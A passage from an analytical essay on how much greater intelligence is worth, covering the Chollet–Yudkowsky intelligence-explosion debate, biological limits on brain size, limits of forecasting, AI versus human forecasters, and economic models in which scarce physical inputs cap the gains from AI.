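| Ape's brain | 1 | 1 |
| Human brain | 4 | 4,000 |

The numbers are the value of what each combination of brain and knowledge can do. Moving from an ape's brain to a human one adds 3 units without accumulated knowledge and 3,999 with it. Adding the knowledge gives the ape nothing and the human 3,996 units. You could correctly credit either intelligence or culture with almost all the value in the bottom right cell, a human with accumulated knowledge, because removing either one would eliminate almost all of it.

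We also can't easily tell which human abilities came first. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that people have evolved alongside culture for about ten thousand generations. If human children are unusually good at absorbing knowledge, that may be a result of living with culture rather than the reason culture began.

### Chollet's case for civilization

Chollet took the cultural explanation further in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". On this view, civilization solves the hard problems, and a more powerful brain alone would not achieve much more.

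Chollet argued that children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human abilities. He also argued that if the brain were the main limit, people with exceptional IQs would gain exceptional control over the world, and they do not. No individual could build an advanced AI system alone, so he expected that no AI system could build a better one alone either. He also thought that science had advanced steadily rather than at an accelerating pace, even though researchers now have far better tools.

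Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. On isolated children, he points out that the visual cortex also fails to develop properly without light, but this doesn't mean the ability to see is stored in the light. Human children have always grown up around other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them.

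He also says the limited power of geniuses is weak evidence about what greater intelligence could do, because all human brains have nearly the same design. A new mental ability that needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, would appear complete in only about one person in a thousand. Selection could not easily build complex abilities that way, so even Einstein had no major mental machinery that other people lack. Judging the limits of intelligence by human geniuses would be like concluding that humans can't build rockets because the cleverest chimpanzees never have.

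This answer also weakens the argument from humans. If the differences between people are too small to show the limits of intelligence, they are also a poor guide to how much a far more intelligent mind could gain.

Yudkowsky's main example of one system surpassing a civilization is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. People had built up knowledge of the game over many centuries, and no one could have become a master without learning from others. After three days, AlphaGo Zero was far better than any human. Yudkowsky also cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online.

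The Go example refutes the claim that no single system can surpass what a civilization has learned. But a program can play millions of games of Go inside a computer, and the winner of each is certain. A medical researcher has to wait to see whether patients recover, and civilization's stored knowledge includes the results of such tests. Kasparov's win is weaker evidence because he had learned from generations of other players. It shows that one well-taught mind can beat a large group that has trouble coordinating, but not that a mind can do without culture.

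Chollet makes a stronger point when he says that the rest of civilization limits what a better brain can do, but that limit may still leave room for large gains. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster but who can't do new physical experiments. He guesses that their progress might be only 50 times faster, which would still be an enormous gain.

### Why our brains stopped growing

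Some people argue that humans must be near the point where more intelligence is no longer worth having, because otherwise natural selection would have made us more intelligent.

A larger brain certainly has major drawbacks. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest, and 65% in newborns. A large head also makes birth more difficult, but Yudkowsky doubts that birth sets a hard limit, because some mothers have survived giving birth to people with unusually large heads. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than modern humans.

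Larger brains also have a wiring problem, because signals have further to travel along axons, the fibres that connect neurons. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes signals only about 40% faster. Communication already accounts for 80% of the energy used by the human cortex.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they are less reliable. Neurons fire when tiny channels in their surface open, and heat sometimes opens a channel by accident. The thinnest axons in the brain probably send about six false signals a second. If they were slightly thinner, they would send more than 100. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who helped calculate the minimum axon width, doubts there is a hard limit on what brains can do and thinks diminishing returns are more likely.

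The rarity of large brains is further evidence that their benefits often don't outweigh their drawbacks. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* argues that human brains became large mainly because the fast growth of the foetal brain continued into early infancy, through changes in the activity of a few regulating genes. Many species have evolved through changes of this kind. If such a simple change usually brought a large advantage, more species should have evolved brains like ours.

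But these constraints apply to brains made of neurons in animals that have to find food. A design that uses too much energy for a hunter-gatherer may be practical for someone with cheap electricity. Natural selection also had to modify existing brains, while an engineer can start with a new design. Limits on the growth of the human brain are therefore weak evidence about the value of greater intelligence without those constraints.

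Fitness is also a poor measure of value. John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, had one child. Selection among individuals depends little on social value, since rivals can copy a better spear without having to grow and feed the brain that invented it. Some of the most valuable uses of intelligence are very new. People have been writing for only about 200 generations, so selection has had little time to favour minds that are good at science.

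### What evolution selected for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used the difference between fitness and usefulness to challenge the comparison with apes. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument that evolution did not select chimpanzees mainly for making technology, doing science or building up culture. Fairly simple changes might therefore have made them much better at these things, but selection did not favour those changes. He argued that when circumstances changed and these abilities became advantageous, our ancestors improved at them very quickly.

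Similarly, someone new to typing may double her speed in a few weeks because she had practised so little before. Her progress is no evidence that a professional typist could double hers with a little more practice. If Christiano is right, part of the human gain came from correcting a neglected weakness, and developers who try to make AI systems useful from the beginning should expect steadier progress.

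In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcribed discussion, Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are not useful because their intelligence is not general. Evolution did not select humans to build nuclear power plants either. It selected them for things like making stone tools and outwitting one another, and the resulting abilities also worked for physics and chemistry. He concluded that a fairly small addition to an ape's brain can enable it to do a huge range of new tasks, whatever the reason the addition evolved.

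Both sides accept that modest changes to the brain had enormous consequences. They disagree about whether the gains would have come more gradually if selection had favoured technology all along, and we can't rerun evolution to find out.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* considers three possible main reasons why chimpanzees lack advanced culture and gives a probability for each. Cultural skills may not be very useful to an animal with limited general ability (40%), they may be useful but not favoured by selection (45%), or they may be too complex for such an animal to evolve (15%). Christiano's argument depends on the second reason. Language is a plausible example of it, because language requires both a speaker and a listener, and listeners risk being deceived. However, chimpanzees and other animals help one another even to their own disadvantage, so selection can sometimes overcome such problems.

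The first reason would better support the view that general intelligence was decisive. If culture becomes useful only above a certain level of ability, a small increase that takes a species past that level can be worth far more than the same increase below it.

### From one step to the next

The step from apes to humans rules out the pessimistic view that large gains in ability always require exponentially more hardware. Our ancestors became capable of science without needing a hundred times as many neurons, though they did need millions of years of selection, which improved the brain in other ways. The reasons our brains stopped growing also have much to do with food, birth and the properties of neurons, so they give us little reason to think that human intelligence is near the highest possible level.

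But we can't infer from the comparison what another step of the same size would be worth. Even if intelligence were a single quantity, apes and modern humans would give us only two points on the curve, and very different curves can pass through both. In the made-up example, a fourfold increase in brain size raised value from 1 to 4,000. If every fourfold increase multiplies value by 4,000, the next one raises it to 16 million. If most of the first gain came from becoming able to accumulate knowledge, and value now rises only in proportion to brain size, the next one raises it to 16,000. If people can already understand nearly everything useful, value stays close to 4,000.

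Yudkowsky considers the possibility that the largest gains happen only once, when a species first becomes able to accumulate knowledge. Going from sharing no knowledge to sharing a little may matter more than going from a little to a lot. He replies that humans may be only just past this threshold. People still pass on what they know slowly, through speech and writing, and the printing press seems to have brought large gains long after both appeared. He also strongly doubts that we have passed every important threshold, since humans can't copy their minds or redesign their own brains.

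These are good reasons to take further large gains seriously, but they come from thinking about what other minds might be able to do. The ape comparison provides no example of a threshold above the human level.

It may also describe a gain that AI systems don't need to repeat. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that human abilities took off when each generation could build on what the previous one had learned, instead of starting almost from nothing. Developers don't train AI systems the way evolution produced humans, so the post concludes that there is little reason to expect the same jump. Language models learn from humanity's written knowledge from the start. They may still gain from sharing new knowledge more quickly and accurately than people can, but we can't tell from the history of apes and humans how much that would be worth.

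## How far better reasoning can improve prediction and decisions

The fourth premise of the argument from humans is that nothing outside the mind soon limits the gains from intelligence. Information could be such a limit, because no reasoner can extract more from data than the data contain. If people already extract most of that information, a far more intelligent mind would predict events only slightly better than they do.

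### Irreducible error

Irreducible error is the part of a prediction's error that no reasoner could remove with the data available. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, regardless of earlier tosses, someone who has noticed the bias should always guess heads and will be right 60% of the time. No one can do better using the record of past tosses, because it contains no other information about the next one. Someone who guesses heads on 60% of tosses and tails on the rest will be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

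Forecasters usually give probabilities, and researchers often grade them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a forecaster who gives heads a 60% chance scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 on average. There is nothing more to learn about the coin, so knowledge can improve the expected score by 0.01 but can't reduce it below 0.24.

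Prediction can also fail when nothing is random. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is 16 times its starting size. That takes four doublings, or eight days. Instruments that halve the starting error allow one more doubling, so the forecast is useful for ten days. In symbols, if d is the doubling time, e is the starting error and E is the largest error we can tolerate, the forecast lasts for:

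T = d × log₂(E/e)

Each halving of the measurement error e extends the forecast by two days, so a 30-day forecast would need measurements about 2,000 times as accurate as the original ones. A more intelligent forecaster might build a better model of the atmosphere, but even a perfect model can't make up for errors in the measurements.

Some patterns also take a lot of information to predict only slightly better. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, then makes a second coin whose chance of heads equals the share of heads in those tosses, so 53 heads would give it a 53% chance. We want to forecast one toss of the second coin, and we can choose how many bits of information to remember about the first coin's tosses. A bit is the amount of information in one fair coin toss.

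| What the forecaster remembers | Information stored | Best possible Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0.2500 |
| Whether at least half the tosses were heads | 1 bit | 0.2484 |
| The exact number of heads | About 4.4 bits | 0.2475 |
| Every toss in order | 100 bits | 0.2475 |

The first bit improves the score by 0.0016, the next 3.4 bits improve it by 0.0009, and the remaining 95.6 bits don't improve it at all. Similarly, years of study might improve a long-range political forecast only slightly. But intelligence may still help more in general than it does on these questions, because a good reasoner can recognise them and work on others.

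### Are people near the limit?

Chollet assumes a limit of this kind when he compares intelligence to a ball that can only become rounder. In the March 2026 posts that Noahpinion quotes, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is how efficiently a mind turns experience into skills. He grants that clever people are not quite at the bound and that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

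Smith had raised a similar possibility a year earlier. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart person if asked where to get lunch. Smith suggested that AI may never do much better than thoughtful people at questions like that.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a claim that is easier to test. They argue that few real tasks leave as much room to improve on human performance as chess does, and that many involve events so random that people already perform close to the best possible level. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

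The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related argument in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take over it by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They argued that extra cognitive power helps less over longer time horizons, because the world is messy and uncertainty builds up. An AI system might therefore be far better than people at writing a program but only slightly better at choosing a company's strategy for the next decade.

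Suppose one weather forecaster's predictions are useful up to 10 days ahead and another's up to 16. The better forecaster has no advantage on day 30, when neither's predictions are useful, and little on day 3, when both do well. Her advantage is greatest from day 11 to day 16, when only her predictions are still useful. So greater ability doesn't always help most with the shortest-range predictions, and it can make useful predictions possible further ahead.

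### Replies to the claim

Even if human intelligence is close to optimal for some problems, it may be far from optimal for others. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell argues that evolution fitted human minds to problems with a handful of interacting parts, such as dealing with a small social group. People can keep only about seven items in mind at once. Someone can write down 500 variables in a notebook, but they still have to think about them a few at a time and may miss a pattern that involves all of them.

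Towell's best example is protein folding. A protein's shape depends on how its many parts affect one another, and biologists struggled for decades to predict it. AlphaFold, an AI program from DeepMind, learned to do this from the sequences and shapes of known proteins. Scientists therefore already had the information needed to reduce much of the error that had looked unavoidable. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold shows the benefits of machine memory and speed, which he counts separately from intelligence. His definition would still hold, but an estimate of what better machines are worth should include those benefits too. His suggestion that people can get them from external tools also fits this case poorly, because biologists had computers all along.

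Smith thinks there may be many regularities like this, too complex for a person to grasp or explain, that AI could still use. He calls them "cloud laws" and gives language as an example. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind language with little success, but language models now write fluently.

A mind that can act may also be able to get better data, by choosing more informative experiments or designing better instruments. Smith imagines a rare-earth refinery whose workers wear smart glasses and gloves that record everything they do. AI could use the recordings to suggest small changes, see which work and suggest more. Smith also quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new ones, so the limit is "contact with reality", which is right for a mind that only thinks.

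Sometimes we can control an outcome instead of predicting it. The statistician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues had a machine built that tosses a coin so consistently that it always lands the same way up. The irreducible error in a coin toss therefore depends on who or what tosses the coin and what we can measure. But experiments take time and equipment, which more intelligence may not provide.

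Small advantages can also add up when people compete. Suppose a trader makes bets that double her stake or lose it, wins 52% of them, and always stakes 4% of her money. After 1,000 bets she will typically have a little more than twice her starting money, and after 10,000 she will have about 3,000 times as much. A trader who wins only 50% and stakes the same share will typically lose more than half his money in the first 1,000 bets. The way small advantages add up also partly answers Barak and Edelman. A chess player can win without foreseeing the end of the game, by choosing slightly better moves and revising her plan as she goes.

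Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the founder of an AI forecasting company said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an online market where people bet on events. When Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, asked whether he could do it again, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easiest profits and people with similar systems were competing for the rest. His profits were mostly other traders' losses, so they overstate the social value of his system's advantage, although its bets may have made the market's prices more accurate.

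### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting contests test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction most directly. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a series in which a team of professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions on subjects such as politics, business and science. A team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the actual outcome to the other team's. If the professionals gave 60% to something that happened and the AI team gave 49%, the AI team scores about −20.

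The latest results are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026. The last column of the table converts each average score into a forecast on a single question.

| Season | AI team's average score | AI forecast if the professionals gave the outcome 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
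| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really better. Still, four of the ten professionals each beat every AI system. People took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

In the summer of 2026, AI also won its first Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). During the contest, Metaculus users put the chance of this at 15%. But the Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck strongly affects who wins.

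Researchers also compare AI with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly outperformed others in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. ForecastBench is the institute's own test. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, although the difference could easily be chance.

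Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone. Superforecasters normally work in teams and update their predictions, and teams have done better in experiments. The objection is a good one, although Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a stake in the result. The institute itself accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. The Metaculus contests are a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the human team is recent and its members can discuss the questions.

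Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. In an earlier test, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. The Financial Times found that an AI system predicted American interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did, but according to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market data. We can't use a system that only copies the market to measure how much better than the market a forecaster could be.

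Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had clearly beaten the market prices they were given. The test was stricter than an ordinary 5% test, which about 26 of 527 forecasters with no real advantage would pass by luck. The superforecasters' median and a Cassi system came closest.

But market prices are not the best possible forecasts either. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the consensus on busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the consensus gave better results than the consensus alone. The AI must have used some information that the traders had missed or underweighted, so at least part of the remaining error could be reduced.

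Much of AI's advantage may come from reading more rather than from drawing better conclusions. The forecaster Robert de Neufville thought in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best people, but he says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he has changed his mind. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read public Ethiopian election results in Amharic, which few forecasters would have had the time or the language skills to do. He also notes that AI systems still fail to open some web pages, which should be easy to fix.

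So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up in the narrow sense that AI hasn't clearly passed the best human teams. However, AI would have to reach the human level before passing it, whether or not people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. If they are, AI scores should now level off. The small change between spring and summer is well within the range of chance, so it doesn't show that this has begun. Top forecasters also now use AI for research, so we can no longer judge from a close contest how well people would do alone.

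### How much room is left

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* tries to estimate how much better forecasts could become. It starts with a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues, who found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football games and 6% on box-office takings. Reeves takes this as a sign that most of the remaining error cannot be reduced.

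Alexander replies that football is a poor guide because leagues try to make their games hard to predict. Few people would watch a sport with a known winner, so leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep the teams evenly matched. The football markets' Brier scores were only 0.04 better than those of a forecaster who says 50% every time. On Metaculus, where most questions concern geopolitics, professionals were 0.13 better. A perfect forecaster would be 0.25 better, so the professionals have removed about half of the error by this measure. At most 0.12 points remain, and some of that error must be impossible to remove.

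The proportion probably varies by question. Alexander suggests that a question such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may involve very little randomness. Someone who really understood both AI and economics might be able to answer it confidently, even though present forecasters can't.

Alexander then makes three rough guesses about where AI will level off. In the first, AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models. In the second, it improves on them by as much as the best forecasting team improved on ordinary professionals. The third is based on chess. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have let people win again, but the handicap needed has since grown to about 2.4 pawns. If the market puts a 50% chance on an event that will happen, Alexander estimates that the best possible AI would put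 the chance at 54% to 62% on average. He admits that the guesses depend on loose analogies, but he still thinks it about 70% likely that AI will go far beyond the best people.

Chess and mathematics show that there can be a lot of room for improvement beyond the human level. People had studied chess for centuries and had good reason to think the best players were close to perfect, but machines have kept getting better. In mathematics, AI has settled problems that defeated people for decades, such as the Jacobian conjecture. Neither subject has the irreducible error that affects forecasting, such as predicting an election. The rules and the position on the board contain everything needed to find the best move, and a proof follows from its axioms without any new measurements. People fell short because they could not search or reason well enough. Many other problems are like this, including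 writing software and designing a circuit to a fixed specification.

### From forecasts to decisions

For a gain of 4 to 12 percentage points, individual forecasts would have to change by more than that. Suppose the market gives 50% to each of many events, half of which really have a 75% chance of happening and half a 25% chance. A forecaster who can tell them apart gives 75% to the first group and 25% to the second. She gave 75% to three-quarters of the events that happen, so her average forecast for those events is 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 25% = 62.5%, which is 12.5 points above the market's. The top of Alexander's range could therefore mean changing each forecast by about 25 points.

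An example shows what that might be worth. A shopkeeper faces a possible strike at her supplier. A strike would cost her $10,000 in lost sales unless she spent $5,000 on extra stock beforehand. If she knows only that the chance is 50%, she can expect to lose $5,000 whatever she does. With the better forecasts, she buys the stock when the chance is 75%, at a cost of $5,000, and goes without it when the chance is 25%, for an expected loss of $2,500. Each forecast comes up half the time, so her average loss falls to $3,750, a saving of 25%.

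But if the extra stock costs $8,000, it is worth buying only when the chance of a strike is above 80%. At that price the shopkeeper would never buy it, with or without the better forecasts, so the forecasts would save her nothing.

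## What intelligence is worth when other inputs are scarce

Even a perfect plan needs people, machines and materials to carry it out. A shortage of these could limit the gains from intelligence, just as missing information can. In *Intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording gives the example of a baseball batter. A better brain would help the batter predict where the ball will go, but some balls would still be too fast or out of reach.

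In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu turn this idea into a model of the whole economy. They conclude that the gains from adding intelligence eventually shrink to nothing unless physical inputs grow too.

### Two sectors that need each other

The model divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. The intelligence sector covers work that someone could do remotely, such as writing software. The physical sector covers work that needs a body or a machine on the spot, such as driving a truck. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although they take a lot of thought. The two sectors together produce the economy's output, Y:

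Y = [aP^r + (1 − a)I^r]^(1/r)

Here P is the physical sector's contribution and I is the intelligence sector's. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the physical sector matters, and r, which is always below 1, sets how easily one sector can replace the other. If r is negative, the two are complements, and an economy with no physical inputs produces nothing, however much intelligence it has. If r is positive, they are substitutes, and intelligence can produce something on its own.

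Suppose P stays at 1 and a is 0.5. With r = −1, raising I from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/10) = 1.82. As I grows further, the term 0.5/I shrinks towards zero, so output approaches a limit of 1/0.5 = 2. With r = 0.5, the same increase in I raises output from 1 to (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √10)² = 4.33, and output has no upper limit as I grows.

| Intelligence (I) | Output if r = −1 | Output if r = −0.67 | Output if r is almost 0 | Output if r = 0.5 |
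|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.11 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.64 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 2.83 | None | None |

Returns to intelligence diminish in every column. With r = 0.5, each extra unit of intelligence still adds at least 0.25 units of output, but with r = −1 the gain shrinks towards zero as intelligence increases. When I is 100 and r is −1, one more unit of intelligence adds only about 0.0002 units. Doubling the physical inputs would raise output from 1.98 to 3.92.

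In this model, I is an amount of intelligent work. It can rise because AI systems become more capable or because companies run more copies of them, and the ceiling is the same either way.

### What value r has

Economists usually describe r through the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of 0.6 means that if intelligence becomes 10% cheaper relative to physical inputs, firms use about 6% more of it relative to those inputs. An elasticity below 1 means r is negative, so there is a ceiling.

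Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity of substitution between the intelligence and physical sectors at 0.6, which makes r about −0.67. They acknowledge that nobody has measured this elasticity directly. They borrowed the figure from estimates of how easily American manufacturers substitute between workers and machinery, reasoning that workers resemble the intelligence sector and machinery resembles the physical sector. But factory workers also do physical work, such as lifting, carrying and assembling things. The estimates also come from ordinary differences in costs, so they are a weak guide to what would happen if intelligence became a hundred times as plentiful.

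The weight a matters as well. Kording and Marinescu set it at 0.2 to illustrate a particular path of wages, rather than estimating it from data. If P and I both start at 1 and r is −0.67, a weight of 0.2 puts the ceiling at about 11 times the starting output, compared with 2.8 times for a weight of 0.5. They also try values of r from −1 to −0.1. With the weight at 0.2, a hundredfold rise in intelligence multiplies output by 4.8 when r is −1 and by 33 when r is −0.1. The ceiling rises from 5 to almost 10 million times the starting output over the same range, so it can be too high to matter.

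Economists' assumptions differ. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also treats physical capital and thinking as complements. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) uses an elasticity of 1 because physical capital's share of income has been fairly stable in most economies, but notes that existing estimates are not about AI. The choice of elasticity can reverse a conclusion. In the main version of the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises wages if the elasticity is above about 0.67 and lowers them if it is below.

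Kording and Marinescu also offer more general evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. They cite the Swedish study in which ability levels off among top earners, but the larger Finnish and Norwegian studies found the opposite. They also cite psychologist Lewis Terman's long-running American study of children with IQs above 140, which excluded two future Nobel prizewinners because their scores were too low. This is weak evidence, because more than 99% of children score below 140.

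Their evidence from research is better. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that American research effort has grown many times over since the 1930s, while progress per unit of effort has fallen steeply. Improving computer chips at the historical pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This shows diminishing returns to adding researchers, but a shortage of equipment may not be the cause. The easiest discoveries may have come first, in which case more laboratories would not help much either.

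The spread of computers is a closer parallel to AI. Computing became vastly cheaper, yet information technology added no more than about 1 percentage point to yearly growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. We would expect this if computing needed scarce physical inputs. But the computers of that time could do only a small part of the intelligence sector's work, so people may have been the scarce input. Kording and Marinescu take the small early effects of chatbots as further evidence that physical inputs limit the gains, although those effects could also reflect slow adoption.

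### The price of genius

Scarcity also affects how we should interpret the high pay of very able people. Amodei has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models what would happen to knowledge work if such geniuses were available in almost unlimited numbers.

In their model, questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers apply existing knowledge by inferring answers from the known one, as a paralegal does when applying precedents to an ordinary case. This works less well for questions further from the known answer. At distance d, a routine answer is worth 1 − d/q, where q is the distance at which it becomes worthless.

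Geniuses create new knowledge. They can answer any question exactly, but the effort grows with the square of the distance, so the net value of their answer is 1 − cd², where c measures how hard they find it to move beyond what people know. Suppose q is 0.25 and c is 2:

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Genius | Advantage of the genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
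| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A manager with only a few geniuses should give them questions at a distance of about 0.25 from the known answer, where routine workers are useless but geniuses can still answer without enormous effort. As geniuses become more plentiful, the manager also gives them questions where their advantage is smaller. The last questions they take over are those right next to the known answer, where a genius is no better than anyone else.

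The next table shows what follows from this. In a competitive market, a genius earns roughly the value that one more genius would add, so the last column also approximates the price of a genius's answer.

| Share of questions that geniuses can take | Average value per question | Value added by one more genius answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
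| 90% | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| All | 0.83 | 0 |

The total value more than triples, while the price of one more answer falls to zero. So part of what employers now pay for exceptional ability reflects its scarcity. Valuing each of a million AI geniuses at what a human genius earns today would greatly overestimate what the last one adds. But a low price would not mean that genius was worth little, just as water is cheap because it is plentiful, even though we would miss it more than diamonds.

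In the model, adding more geniuses also has a different effect from making each one better. Once there are enough to take every question, further copies add nothing. But if c falls from 2 to 1, so that new ground is half as hard for each genius, the average value of an answer rises from 0.83 to 0.92. Almost all of this gain comes from distant questions. At a distance of 0.5, an answer's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while at 0.1 it rises only from 0.98 to 0.99.

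Agrawal and colleagues make two assumptions that probably understate the value of abundant genius. First, they assume that each new answer disappears after use, when in reality people can build on it. If the answer at a distance of 0.25 became public, a routine worker could use it to answer the question at 0.3, and the value of the worker's answer would rise from 0 to 0.8. They also assume that the set of questions never grows, whereas discoveries usually raise new ones. Reusing answers and raising new questions would both keep up the demand for geniuses.

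In the short run, demand could be lower than the model's final outcome suggests, because managers may keep sending routine questions to routine workers even once AI can answer them better. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a similar concern, that the supply of genius may exceed demand until firms reorganise their work and invest in whatever else they need to use the new answers.

### Who earns the money when intelligence is cheap

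If intelligence stops being scarce, something else will earn the high price. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), a comment on *Genius on Demand*, the economist Luis Garicano examines what that might be by comparing the amount of compute with the number of problems ready for AI to work on.

Suppose each solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80% of the problems it tries, so an attempt is worth $80 on average. If there are more problems than compute can handle, the owners of the compute collect the $80. If there is more compute than problems, some of it goes unused and its price falls to zero. The owners of the problems then keep the $80, and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs.

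That outcome requires AI to work without human help. If each problem still needs a person, for instance to accept legal responsibility, human time becomes the scarce input and workers collect the income. Garicano gives radiology as an example. Some AI systems could beat radiologists on benchmarks by 2017, but in 2025 demand for radiologists and their wages were at record highs. Hospitals still needed someone to handle unusual cases and take responsibility for the result.

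People can also create new problems for AI to work on. Someone has to turn a vague need into a clear task, supply the right data and check the answer. If this costs $30 per problem and an attempt is worth $80, firms keep creating tasks until compute is scarce again and earns the remaining $50. If it costs $90, nobody creates new tasks and extra compute is worthless. A more able AI that solved 95% of problems would make attempts worth $95, so the $90 tasks would become worth creating and demand for AI would rise.

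### Whether intelligence can relax the limits

Kording and Marinescu derive their ceiling by holding physical inputs fixed. But people have long used intelligence to get more from physical inputs. AI could do the same by designing better robots, finding substitutes for scarce materials or making factories more productive.

A small change to the worked example shows how much this matters. Keep r at −1 and a at 0.5, but suppose each tenfold rise in intelligence also doubles the work that physical inputs can do:

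| Intelligence (I) | Physical inputs (P) | Output | Output if P stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.33 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.69 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 15.87 | 2.00 |

The two sectors are as strongly complementary as before, but output no longer has an upper limit. It now roughly doubles with every tenfold rise in intelligence, so returns still diminish.

Robots are the most important case. A reader's comment below Kording's post suggests that the main thing holding robots back may be their intelligence, not their hardware. If so, better AI would improve robots almost as quickly as it improves everything else. Kording and Marinescu expect slower progress. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, halving roughly every 13 years, while the price of having AI do a given task has recently halved about every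 six months. But a robot's price doesn't measure how much it can do, and for most of those 30 years engineers had no capable AI to control robots or help design them.

Kording and Marinescu also answer that even if robots took over much physical work, we could rename the two sectors the "human domain" and the "machine domain". The tasks that only people could do profitably would then limit output. With this answer they keep the mathematics but concede much of the critics' point, because the limit would move as machines improved. If machines could do everything, the limit would disappear. They think this unlikely because complex robots are expensive and governments may restrict them.

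Restrepo (2025) models that extreme case. He assumes that AI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with compute. As compute expands, the economy automates all the work that is essential to growth, even if people keep doing some of the rest. Output then rises linearly with compute, so each extra unit of compute adds as much as the last.

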